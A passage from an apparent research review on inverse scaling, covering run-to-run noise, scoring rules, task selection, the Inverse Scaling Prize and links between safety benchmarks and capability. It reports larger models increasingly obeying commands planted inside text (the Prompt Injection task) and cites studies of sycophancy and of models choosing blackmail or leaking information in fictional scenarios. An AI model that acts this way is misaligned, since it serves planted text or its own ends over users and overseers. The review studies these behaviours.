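On large benchmarks, retraining rarely reverses a 2-point gain. Still, when both are expressed in the same units, the variation between runs is larger than the sampling error on 5 of Madaan and colleagues' 14 benchmark versions, including MMLU and Natural Questions. They describe this variation as generally well below the confidence interval, but a 95% interval extends almost two standard errors each way. Wang similarly found that two copies of a model showed significant differences more often than sampling error would predict on Natural Questions, but less often on HellaSwag.

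Variation between runs shows whether a dip would recur if developers retrained the models and gave them the same test, while sampling error shows whether it would recur on new questions. A reversal is convincing only if it would recur in both cases.

More recent papers also find that scores vary between training runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale* (2026, title shortened) reports average scores across tasks of 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% for three training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. Scores on single tasks may vary more than these averages. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between runs of fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts an existing model, was about twice the usual sampling error.

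Training several copies of a large model to measure noise is expensive, but checkpoints from a single training run can be used instead. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting parameters in ten and the order of the training text in the other ten. Benchmarks on which scores varied more across these models also tended to vary more across a single model's late checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). On ARC-Challenge, scores ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. A true gain of 1 point from one size to the next could therefore look like a drop if the developers had stopped training slightly earlier.

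Averaging scores over a model's last few checkpoints removes some of the noise between checkpoints. When Heineman and colleagues did this for the models they used to fit scaling laws, predictions for a 13-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 30 tasks. They also found that scores on a benchmark such as BoolQ can have little sampling error and still vary a lot from one checkpoint to the next.

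A training run that goes wrong can make a larger model score worse than a smaller one. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Larger models consistently did better, except on tasks where every size scored near chance. But two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in training loss, and these were the only two runs with outlying accuracy. With only one run per size, there would have been a 20% chance that the largest model was one of these two. Accuracy could then drop at the largest size on several tasks at once, which would look like a systematic effect of scale.

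Results on single questions vary much more between training runs than scores on whole benchmarks do. Zhong and colleagues first compared one BERT model with the next larger one. Only the smaller model was right on 4.5% of questions, and only the larger was right on 7%. But two models of the smaller size, fine-tuned with different seeds, had almost the same accuracy and still disagreed on 8% of questions, so each was right where the other was wrong on about 4%. The apparent reversals were therefore barely more common than a change of seed alone would produce.

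Averaging over many runs helps separate real declines from noise. Between the smallest and largest sizes, accuracy fell by at least 40 percentage points on 4.2% of questions, compared with 0.35% between the mixed groups that control for chance. The larger model is therefore worse on at least 3.9% of questions. For the two neighbouring sizes, the same method gives at least 1.2%, but the Benjamini–Hochberg correction identifies no declines because it requires very small p-values, which are impossible with only a few runs. With two runs per size, for example, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 6.

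### When training runs split into two groups

Variation between runs is most misleading when a skill is all or nothing. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while a shortcut moves whichever auxiliary verb comes first. On sentences where only the correct rule works, most three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some had learned the shortcut and scored 0%. A developer who trained one model at each size might therefore see accuracy fall from 70% to 0%. The drop would be significant under any test for sampling error, and the developer could find out that it was due to chance only by training more models.

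Zhao and colleagues trained four-layer models to count from one given number to another, using sequences of at most 30 numbers, and tested them on sequences of 60. As the models got wider, average accuracy over 250 seeds per size fell and then rose. But among successful runs, those with at least 50% accuracy, the average rose throughout. The U-shape in the overall average came from the chance of success, which fell and then recovered.

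The average can fall in this way because it combines three quantities:

average = s · a + (1 − s) · f

where s is the chance of success, a the accuracy of successful runs and f the accuracy of failed ones. An invented example shows the effect:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Accuracy if successful | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy if failed | 10% | 10% | 10% |
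| Average accuracy | 58% | 38% | 86.5% |

With one run per size, 43% of families would score 70, 10, 95, a deep U. Another 29% would score 70, 80, 95, a smooth rise, and 11% would score 10, 10, 95, which looks emergent. All of these families have the same underlying relation between scale and performance.

Zhao and colleagues call the U-shape an artefact of the changing chance of success, which is a fair description of what successful models can do. But the chance of success also matters to a developer who pays for one training run, and medium-sized models in this example do worse on average than small ones. That fall in the average is a reversal, although the curve from any single set of runs is weak evidence for it.

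It isn't clear how often this happens in large language models, because the counting and grammar models were small. In the MMLU experiment, the split in Qwen2.5-0.5B disappeared in the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, which consistently scored around or above chance with the same mixture of training text. The ten 7-billion-parameter models varied little on standard benchmarks, which also suggests that such splits are uncommon at that size, at least on tasks the models have already begun to learn.

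### Which errors inflate the count

If reversals are rare, noise adds more of them to a raw count than it hides. Suppose 95 of 100 steps between neighbouring sizes are true gains of 2 points and the other 5 are true falls of 2 points. With 200 questions and the error from Wang's rule, 28% of the steps will appear to have the opposite sign. That creates about 27 false reversals and hides about 1 real one, so the study records about 30 reversals instead of 5.

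| Source of error | Effect on the number of reversals |
|---|---|
| Counting every dip on a short test | Inflates |
| Sorting chance-level tasks by shape with only three sizes | Inflates |
| Running many tests without correction | Inflates |
| Widely spaced sizes | Deflates |
| Requiring significance on a short test | Deflates |
| Treating scores on the same questions as separate tests | Deflates, if the study requires significance |
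| One training run per size | Either, but usually inflates a raw count if reversals are rare |

Whether a study is more likely to overcount or undercount reversals depends on its counting rule. A study that counts any dip, or any pair of models in which the smaller leads by a few questions, probably overstates the reversal rate. A study that counts only drops that remain statistically significant after correction for thousands of comparisons almost certainly understates it. Sorting curves by eye, as in BIG-bench, can err either way, because a person may ignore a real dip in a curve that rises overall or see a decline in a few noisy points.

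## How the scoring rule changes the shape of a curve

A longer test or a second training run can expose a false dip, but neither changes the scoring rule. The same answers can give a smooth curve under one rule and a sudden jump under another. Giving credit only for a perfect answer mostly affects whether a curve looks smooth or emergent, which doesn't change the reversal rate. Multiple-choice scoring can distort that rate more, because it can make an improvement look like a decline.

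### All-or-nothing scores

Under exact match, an answer scores 1 if it is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the reference answer has k tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then p^k. For k = 10:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
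|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |

Each step removes two wrong tokens, but the exact-match score rises by less than 3 points in one step and by 32 in the next. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. On 200 questions, a model with p = 0.5 has an 82% chance of scoring zero, the same score as a model that can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed this as an explanation for emergent scaling. They assume that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, so that

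p = exp(−(c/N)^a)

exact match = p^k = exp(−k(c/N)^a)

where a and c are positive constants. Nothing in these formulas changes abruptly. But with a large k and a logarithmic scale for N, the exact-match curve stays near zero for a long stretch and then climbs steeply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy under exact match jumped suddenly as the models got larger. The improvement became smooth when the same answers were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match.

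"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines which scoring rules produced the BIG-bench abilities that Jason Wei had labelled emergent by hand. Only 4 of the suite's 39 preferred rules produced any, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of these abilities. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the choice of rule creates emergence. Judging by names like "gender_minority_bias_score", many of the 39 rules probably apply to only a few tasks. And if exact match and multiple-choice accuracy are also used for most of the tasks that improve smoothly, we would expect them to account for most of the emergent abilities anyway.

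Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo weakened their claim between versions of the paper. They wrote in the preprint that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but in the published version that it was "possibly responsible for some" of them.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

Wei and colleagues had already checked whether the scoring rule explained their results. On six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA showed emergence, they measured cross-entropy loss on the reference answers, the same kind of loss used in pretraining. It improved with scale on all six, even among models that scored close to chance. The smaller models were therefore learning something that the usual scores didn't measure.

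They then rescored three tasks with written answers, using every rule BIG-bench provides for those tasks, including some that give partial credit. The jump remained under every rule. They concluded that exact-match scoring explains the jump at most in part.

Some partial-credit rules are also abrupt. BLEU, a machine-translation score, multiplies together the overlap between two texts in runs of one, two, three and four words. An answer with no matching four-word run therefore scores zero, even if it is a perfect three-word answer. In simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, both BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, another overlap score, changed sharply with small changes in the error rate per token. A jump that remains after a switch from exact match to BLEU is thus weaker evidence than one that remains after a switch to edit distance.

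For multiple-choice tasks, the usual smooth alternative is the Brier score. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the ideal ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better. LaMDA's jumps on BIG-bench's multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this score.

The Brier score can improve without any gain in accuracy. If a model puts all its probability on one of four options at random, its Brier score is 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. If it spreads its probability evenly instead, it scores 0.75 on every question, which is half that average, even though its accuracy is still at chance. A smooth early improvement may therefore show only that models have become less overconfident.

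Du and colleagues still found a loss threshold on MMLU and C-Eval, a suite of Chinese exam questions, when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer or the Brier score. The Brier score improved before the loss reached the threshold, but it was still no better than random guessing.

The scoring rule explains some emergent curves but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reaches the same conclusion, citing sharp transitions in continuous scores and in the loss on single examples. Zhao and colleagues also found that their results on lucky and unlucky training runs held under continuous loss measures.

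### Can exact match create a reversal?

If each of an answer's k tokens independently has the same chance p of being right, the chance of an exact match is p^k. This rises whenever p does, so exact match can't put two models in the wrong order. But it can exaggerate or hide a real fall in p. With ten tokens, a drop in p from 0.90 to 0.88 lowers the score from 35% to 28%. An equal drop from 0.50 to 0.48 leaves the score at about 0.1%, so no ordinary test would detect it.

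Because real answers have easy and hard tokens, an exact-match score can fall while a partial-credit score rises. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and a smaller model gets each right 60% of the time. A larger model gets one right 95% of the time and the other 30%. The average rises from 60% to 62.5%, but the chance of a perfect answer falls from 36% to 28.5%, assuming errors on the two tokens are independent. This requires the larger model to be much worse at one of the tokens, so the reversal on that token is real, and the scoring rule only determines whether it shows up in the total.

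Scores that subtract one result from another are riskier, because they can fall when nothing has got worse. McKenzie and colleagues found this problem in one of the scores they offered entrants in their contest for examples of inverse scaling. The score compares a model's log-odds on two prompts. If the prompts are really two unrelated tasks, and larger models improve faster on one than on the other, the difference can look like inverse scaling even though both improve. They required a strong justification for using the score, and no winning task used it. BIG-bench has scores with names such as "difference_score" and "gender_bias_score", so a similar problem could affect some of its social-bias tasks, which supply four of its five inverse curves.

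### Probability on the wrong options

Multiple-choice accuracy also depends on the wrong options, as the first section explained, so it can disagree with other scores. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.30 but raises one wrong option from 0.15 to 0.40. Of the other two options, one falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the other stays at 0.05. The remaining probability is on text outside the options.

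| Score | Smaller model | Larger model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.20 | 0.30 | Better |
| Right answer's share of the four options' total | 40% | 37.5% | Worse |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.65 | Worse |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | Worse |

A larger model may assign more probability to the right answer than a smaller one does, but increase the probability of a particular wrong answer even more. If this happens on enough questions, accuracy on the task falls while the likelihood of the right answers keeps rising.

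In their paper on why benchmark scores are hard to predict, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each stage of this calculation weakens the link between scores and scale. They used five model families, including checkpoints from partway through training, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a family's scores and training compute.

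On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the right answer. Turning log-likelihoods into probabilities doesn't change the order of the models, so rank correlations stayed the same. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the share again. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The ranking of scoring rules, from log-likelihood at the top to accuracy at the bottom, held in at least 82% of the tested combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, whichever type of correlation was used.

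The drop from 90% to 40% is the important one because it happens before any answer is marked right or wrong. The Brier score doesn't avoid it, since it is calculated from the same shares. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either. A shift in probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them can overtake the right answer, so the effects don't simply cancel.

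A question can have a low correlation with compute even if no larger model does worse on it, so these correlations do not measure how often reversals occur. Under accuracy, a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, has no correlation with compute. A question that switches from wrong to right once, and never back, has a rank correlation above 0.75 only if the switch falls within roughly the middle half of the models. Much of the last drop, from probability shares to accuracy, could therefore come from questions on which no larger model does worse.

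One reason the probabilities of right and wrong options rise together may be that larger models are better at recognising what kind of answer the question calls for. Schaeffer and colleagues found that both usually increase with compute, though for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. The prompt can also raise these probabilities. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), listing the options with letters and giving one solved example raised the options' total probability to nearly 100% for every model tested, but accuracy didn't always improve.

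The likelihood of the right answer can also mislead. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. If a larger model prefers "PC" and the test lists only "computer", the listed answer becomes less likely even though the model's knowledge is no worse. They correct for this by adjusting each option's score for how likely the model finds that option in the same kind of task without seeing the particular question. The correction may change which option wins on some questions, and so change the curve, even though the model's probabilities are the same.

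### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat total can also hide reversals among groups of questions. In this invented example, a task has equal numbers of easy and hard questions:

| Accuracy (%) | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 40 | 55 | 45 | 70 |
| Hard questions | 20 | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Whole task | 30 | 30 | 30 | 55 |

The whole task never gets worse, but each half does at some point.

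Wu and Lo studied 56 models from many families on MMLU and five BIG-bench tasks. They scored each answer as −(1 − s)², where s is the right option's share of the probability on all the options, and grouped the questions by difficulty. As training compute increased, scores on hard questions generally fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until scores on the easy questions began their second rise, at about the level of compute where accuracy on the whole task began to rise sharply. The pattern didn't appear on three tasks with no sudden jump in accuracy, including HellaSwag.

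Wu and Lo's definition of difficulty may have produced part of this pattern. They counted a question as easy if models below the jump did well on it on average, then plotted the scores of those same models. Suppose all of these models are guessing, but the medium-sized ones guess more confidently than the smallest and largest. The medium-sized models' correct guesses would then determine which questions count as easy, and their wrong guesses which count as hard. The easy group would show an inverted U and the hard group a U, and the two would cancel out.

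Wu and Lo's sample MMLU questions are consistent with this. On most of them, a 160-million-parameter model strongly favours one option, while a 1-billion-parameter model spreads its probability more evenly. But Wu and Lo chose these questions as illustrations, and some of their hard questions contain a plausible trap, such as a negation that small models miss. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the results of a different set would show how much of the pattern is real.

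Wu and Lo rechecked three tasks using the right answer's probability without dividing it by the total probability of the options. Every stretch of falling scores disappeared on two of them, arithmetic and Persian question answering, so the falls on those tasks depended on how probability was divided among the options.

### Which shares change, and for whom a fall matters

The emergent share of a count depends most on the choice of score. If a smoother score turned all 67 of BIG-bench's emergent tasks into smooth ones, the smooth share would rise from 27.6% to 59.5%. This is an upper limit, since some jumps remain when the score changes. The share of tasks that get worse would still be 2.4%. Some flat tasks could also turn out to trend up or down.

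The inverse and trendless shares are harder to judge. Scoring by likelihood would probably remove some reversals on multiple-choice tasks, but Wei and colleagues compared scoring rules only on tasks they had labelled emergent, so the five inverse tasks remain unchecked.

Likelihood is also less noisy. Heineman and colleagues replaced the usual scores with the negative log-likelihood of the right answer per byte of text, then divided the spread of scores between models by the variation between one model's checkpoints. This ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K. A count based on likelihood should therefore contain fewer false dips.

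The smoother curve is less closely tied to the model's answers. On Persian question answering, Wu and Lo's score had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. When the score was not divided by the options' total, the curve was smoother, but the correlation fell to 0.60.

Whether a fall in accuracy matters therefore depends on how people use the model. In the table of multiple-choice scores, the larger model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.40. Someone who sees only the most likely answer gets the right one from the smaller model and the wrong one from the larger, even though the right answer has become more likely. Someone who draws an answer at random, in proportion to its probability, gets the right one 30% of the time instead of 20%. With five independent draws and a reliable way to check them, such as running tests on code, the chance of finding a right answer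 rises from 67% to 83%.

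## How the choice of tasks and size range changes the rate

People choose a suite's tasks for a purpose rather than sampling them at random from everything a language model might be asked to do, and that purpose affects how many tasks show worse performance as models grow. If half of BIG-bench's tasks concerned social bias, and each kind of task kept its present reversal rate, performance would fall with scale on about 20% of the suite instead of 2.4%. The range of model sizes also affects the rate. On eleven tasks that won prizes because models do worse on them with scale, PaLM's performance declines on one to ten, depending on what counts as a decline.

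### How suites get their tasks

Many of BIG-bench's contributors were looking for tasks that are hard for models, which can raise or lower the reversal rate. Tasks that no model can do rarely count as reversals, so they lower the rate. But people who search for weaknesses also write questions with traps, and larger models may fall into some of these more often, which would raise it. McKenzie and colleagues point out that BIG-bench didn't specifically ask for tasks on which larger models do worse, so this increase may be small.

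They describe MMLU as a suite of tasks that people expect larger models to do better on. Answering exam questions takes factual knowledge, which also helps a model predict text, so a suite like this will contain few reversals even if they are common elsewhere. Ordinary benchmarks still differ from one another. In Hakim's count of individual questions, the share that favoured small models was almost three times as high on BoolQ as on MMLU-STEM.

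Searching for failures raises the measured rate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer, rather than as models get larger. Accuracy didn't fall on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and it fell very little on tasks from an earlier inverse scaling contest, so the researchers designed five main tasks to produce a fall. The share of those tasks on which accuracy falls therefore doesn't measure how often longer reasoning hurts in general.

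### Eleven winners from 99 entries

That earlier contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, is the extreme case of selection. McKenzie and colleagues offered a grand prize of $100,000, second prizes of $20,000 and third prizes of $5,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 entries, 50 in the first round and 49 in the second. Entrants could resubmit improved versions of first-round tasks, so there were fewer than 99 distinct ideas; Wei, Kim and colleagues counted "over eighty" unique submissions. Eleven entries won third prizes, and none won a second or grand prize.

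The prize's 11 winners out of 99 entries can't be used to estimate how common reversals are, because the contest was designed to find them. The judging rules excluded flat, very bumpy or rising curves, so every winning task had to have a falling one. Entrants also had to submit a plot of GPT-3's results, which let them drop ideas that didn't work before entering, and nobody recorded how many they dropped. The judges could also reject a task with a falling curve if they found it unimportant, unsurprising or too narrow, so 11 isn't the number of entries that showed inverse scaling.

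The contest is much better evidence that reversals exist. Each task had at least 300 examples, and crowd workers agreed with at least 98% of the answers on every winning task, so faulty answer keys can't explain the drops in performance. The organisers also tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants couldn't have tuned their tasks to. They withheld the larger prizes partly because many tasks didn't convincingly show that the failure would matter in the real world.

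### The same tasks on PaLM

Wei, Kim and colleagues tested four PaLM models, the largest with 540 billion parameters, on the eleven winning tasks. They labelled the trend inverse on four tasks, U-shaped on six and rising on one. The table gives accuracy in per cent for every task except Prompt Injection, which is scored by loss, so lower is better.

| Task | What the model has to do | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Label |
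|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Use a new definition, such as π = 462 | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds information | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern on request | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection | Ignore a command inside a text | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
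| NeQA | Answer questions with an added "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous quotation a new ending | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid argument | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence, mistakes included | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
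| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its result | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Rising |

McKenzie and colleagues reply that the term "U-shaped" can make results sound better than they are. On Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, NeQA and Modus Tollens, the largest PaLM model still does worse than small ones. Wei, Kim and colleagues also note that the largest model often performs close to or below the smallest.

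The numbers in the reply are correct, but two of the four cases are weak. The gap between the smallest and largest models on NeQA is 3.7 points on 300 questions, which is only about 1.3 standard errors by the rule of thumb for two models on the same test. On Modus Tollens the right answer is always "Yes", so the smallest model's perfect score may show only that it tends to answer "Yes". The drops on Resisting Correction and Memo Trap are much larger than sampling error.

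The same scores support several different counts:

| What counts as getting worse | Tasks out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Performance falls at every step | 1 |
| Wei, Kim and colleagues label the curve inverse | 4 |
| The largest model does worse than the smallest | 8 |
| Performance falls at some step | 10 |

Redefine is the only task on which performance falls across the whole size range. Prompt Injection could arguably count as U-shaped too, since its loss improves from 2.2 to 1.7 at the last step up in model size.

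PaLM 540B's greater scale explains only part of the drop from eleven inverse tasks to four. Without that model, Modus Tollens, Resisting Correction and Hindsight Neglect would still be U-shaped, and Repetitive Algebra would still rise. The largest remaining model, PaLM 62B, took slightly less compute to train than the largest GPT-3 and about half as much as the largest Chinchilla, both of which the contest had used. So four of the seven labels changed within the old range of compute, presumably because PaLM differs from the other families in something besides scale. The wider range accounts for the changes in the other three, NeQA, Memo Trap and Sig Figs.

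GPT-4's results, which McKenzie and colleagues received after the contest, were also mixed. The model did well on Into the Unknown, one of the tasks that still showed inverse scaling with PaLM, but scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, so these scores can't be used to extend the scaling curves.

### An improvement that reversed

Testing a wider range of model sizes can also reveal a decline where a narrower range showed improvement. In Prompt Injection, the model sees several sentences copied or capitalised, along with an instruction not to obey any commands in the sentences that follow. The last sentence contains a command, such as to list the seven dwarfs. McKenzie and colleagues found that loss was high for the smallest models and lower for models trained with about 10^21 FLOPs. Above that level of compute, loss rose in every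 model family.

They suggest that the smallest models can't follow the pattern, medium-sized ones can, and larger ones start to obey the command inside the sentence. A growing ability to follow instructions would then produce the inverted-U curve. Two of the families with extra training to be helpful or follow instructions did worst at large scales, which is consistent with this explanation. Families whose smallest model is already past the turning point show only the fall, so the same task counts as inverse scaling in one family and inverted-U scaling in another.

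The task is scored only by loss, which can rise just because a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer it would have given anyway. The rise in loss therefore doesn't measure how many more commands the larger models obeyed.

### Falls during training

Scale can also mean the amount of text a model has trained on. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested whether performance can fall as this amount grows. They used the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They tested each model at eight points in training, from 4 billion tokens to the end. The tasks were the ten multiple-choice tasks that had won the Inverse Scaling Prize and two versions of TruthfulQA.

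For each task, they fitted

accuracy = b₀ + b₁·log N + b₂·log D + b₃·(log N × log D)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, with all variables put on a common scale. A negative b₂ means that accuracy falls during training, and a negative b₃ means that it falls faster in larger models. All three slopes were negative and significant on five tasks: both versions of TruthfulQA, Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression.

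On three more tasks, only the largest one or two models seemed to decline. The most striking case is Resisting Correction, where the 12-billion-parameter model had been among the best but got worse late in training. A single trend fitted to all 64 scores has clearly positive slopes for both size and training, so it does not show this decline.

The significance tests probably overstate the certainty, because the 64 scores come from only eight training runs and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. Five out of twelve is also not a base rate for falls in score during training, since all twelve tasks had already shown inverse scaling with model size.

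McKenzie and colleagues found similar falls in Anthropic's models, which they tested at 15 points in training. The larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, also declined on Sig Figs and Into the Unknown, where Pythia had shown no clear pattern. On Resisting Correction, the largest model's accuracy fell, rose, and fell again during a single training run. A task's label can therefore depend on both which model sizes the developers built and when they stopped training.

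### Social bias in BIG-bench

Reversals aren't spread evenly over subjects. Four of BIG-bench's five inverse tasks measure social bias. To see how unusual this is, we need to know how many such tasks the suite contains, and a rough grouping by name gives ten that concern bias or toxicity:

| Label in the 210-task classification | Bias and toxicity tasks |
|---|---|
| Worse with scale | bbq_lite, bias_from_probabilities, diverse_social_bias, unqover |
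| Trendless | gender_sensitivity_chinese, gender_sensitivity_english, muslim_violence_bias |
| Emergent | gender_inclusive_sentences_german, hinglish_toxicity |
| Smooth | bbq_lite_json |

By this grouping, 4 of 10 bias and toxicity tasks get worse with scale, compared with 1 of the other 200 (movie_recommendation). The grouping is open to dispute, especially since it was made with the results already known, and someone else might add tasks about ethics or truthfulness. But even if we added ten tasks that don't get worse, the rates would be 20% and 0.5%, so the concentration of worsening tasks in this group doesn't depend on a few doubtful choices.

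Suppose a share w of a suite's tasks concern bias or toxicity, and that the two rates stay at 40% and 0.5%. The suite's reversal rate is then 0.40w + 0.005(1 − w):

| Share of bias and toxicity tasks | Reversal rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 4.8% (BIG-bench) | 2.4% |
| 25% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 20.3% |

Ten tasks are too few to estimate the 40% precisely, but the table shows how much the mix of tasks alone can change the total.

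McKenzie and colleagues attribute falls of this kind to unwanted imitation. The training text contains human prejudices, so a model that predicts the text better also reproduces them better. They give the same explanation for why the largest GPT-3 models produced more toxic text and for why larger models repeated more popular misconceptions on TruthfulQA. They cite work in which later training on human preferences reversed the trend on misconceptions, and other work in which it introduced a political slant that grew with model size. Results from models without that training may therefore not hold for current chat models.

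Reversals also cluster outside bias tasks. In *On the Limits of Scale*, they are concentrated in spatial reasoning across several images, visual perception and some science and engineering subjects. One possible cause, the paper suggests, is that larger models are more likely to choose plausible wrong options. A suite without bias tasks could still have many reversals if it tested a lot of visual perception.

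### Do safety scores rise with capability?

Several groups have compared safety benchmarks with general capability across many models. They pool models from different developers, so their results don't measure how often reversals occur within a model family, but the results show whether bias is an exception among safety tests.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, testing 53 models on 56 benchmarks and keeping the 48 benchmarks that ranked models reliably. In two of the seven subjects covered by the safety benchmarks, privacy and unsafe behaviour, scores had a strong negative correlation with capability, so more capable models tended to do worse. Scores on ethics benchmarks rose with capability.

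Some of these negative correlations follow almost automatically from the scoring. WMDP, one of the unsafe-behaviour benchmarks, tests knowledge that could help someone do harm. A model that knows more of the answers counts as less safe, so greater scientific knowledge lowers its safety score. Desai and colleagues also found that scores on refusing harmful requests and on avoiding needless refusals are strongly inversely related. If larger models in a family refuse more often across the board, they will do better on the first kind of test and worse on the second. A suite with both kinds will therefore record a reversal whether larger models refuse more or less often.

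Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, give a figure for each benchmark. They combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks into one score per model, then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark over 26 chat models. Of the 13 tests they report on alignment, ethics, bias, truthfulness and the oversight of advanced AI, 10 had a positive correlation and 3 a negative one:

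| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| MACHIAVELLI (harmful behaviour in text games) | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 | −0.18 |

Three out of 13 is 23%, but only sycophancy is convincing as an effect of scale. Ren and colleagues had compute estimates for only 21 of the models, and a rank correlation across 21 models has to reach about 0.43 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level.

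BBQ could add either a rising or a falling curve to a suite, depending on the version used; in BIG-bench, scores rose on one version and fell on the other. On BBQ's unambiguous questions, where the passage gives the answer, the correlation with capability was +0.77. Desai and colleagues found that overall BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A model can choose the stereotyped answer because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and bad reasoning tends to become less common as models improve.

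TruthfulQA scores correlated with capability at +0.81 in the chat models and +0.70 in models without chat training, but they fell with size in the Pythia family. These findings are compatible because a trend across many developers' models can differ from the trend within one family.

More recent tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, also show no consistent direction. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose dangerous actions and found this "largely decoupled" from general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models tested, had one of the highest propensity scores, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly capable, had a much lower one. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on knowledge tests with behaviour in fictional scenarios that gave models an incentive to blackmail someone or leak information. Across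 21 models, those with higher knowledge scores tended to avoid these actions less often (a correlation of −0.44), although they were better at completing ordinary tasks (+0.60).

Correlations from small groups of models can easily be misleading. Wang, Han and colleagues saw what looked like a trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

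## How well smooth trends have predicted larger models

Researchers test whether a trend continues by fitting it to smaller models and comparing its forecast with a larger model's score. On ordinary benchmarks, these forecasts have missed scores on individual tasks by 2 to 4 percentage points on average, and by 6 to 11 points on the worst task. An earlier attempt on BIG-bench, whose tasks are more varied, was much less accurate.

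### Filling gaps in BIG-bench

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, collected 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families. They trained a small neural network to predict each score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. Then they hid some of the results and compared the network's predictions with them:

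| Hidden results | Typical error (points) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 5.0 | 95% |
| A group of tasks, for a group of families | 8.4 | 86% |
| Everything from the largest GPT-3 | 13.1 | 70% |
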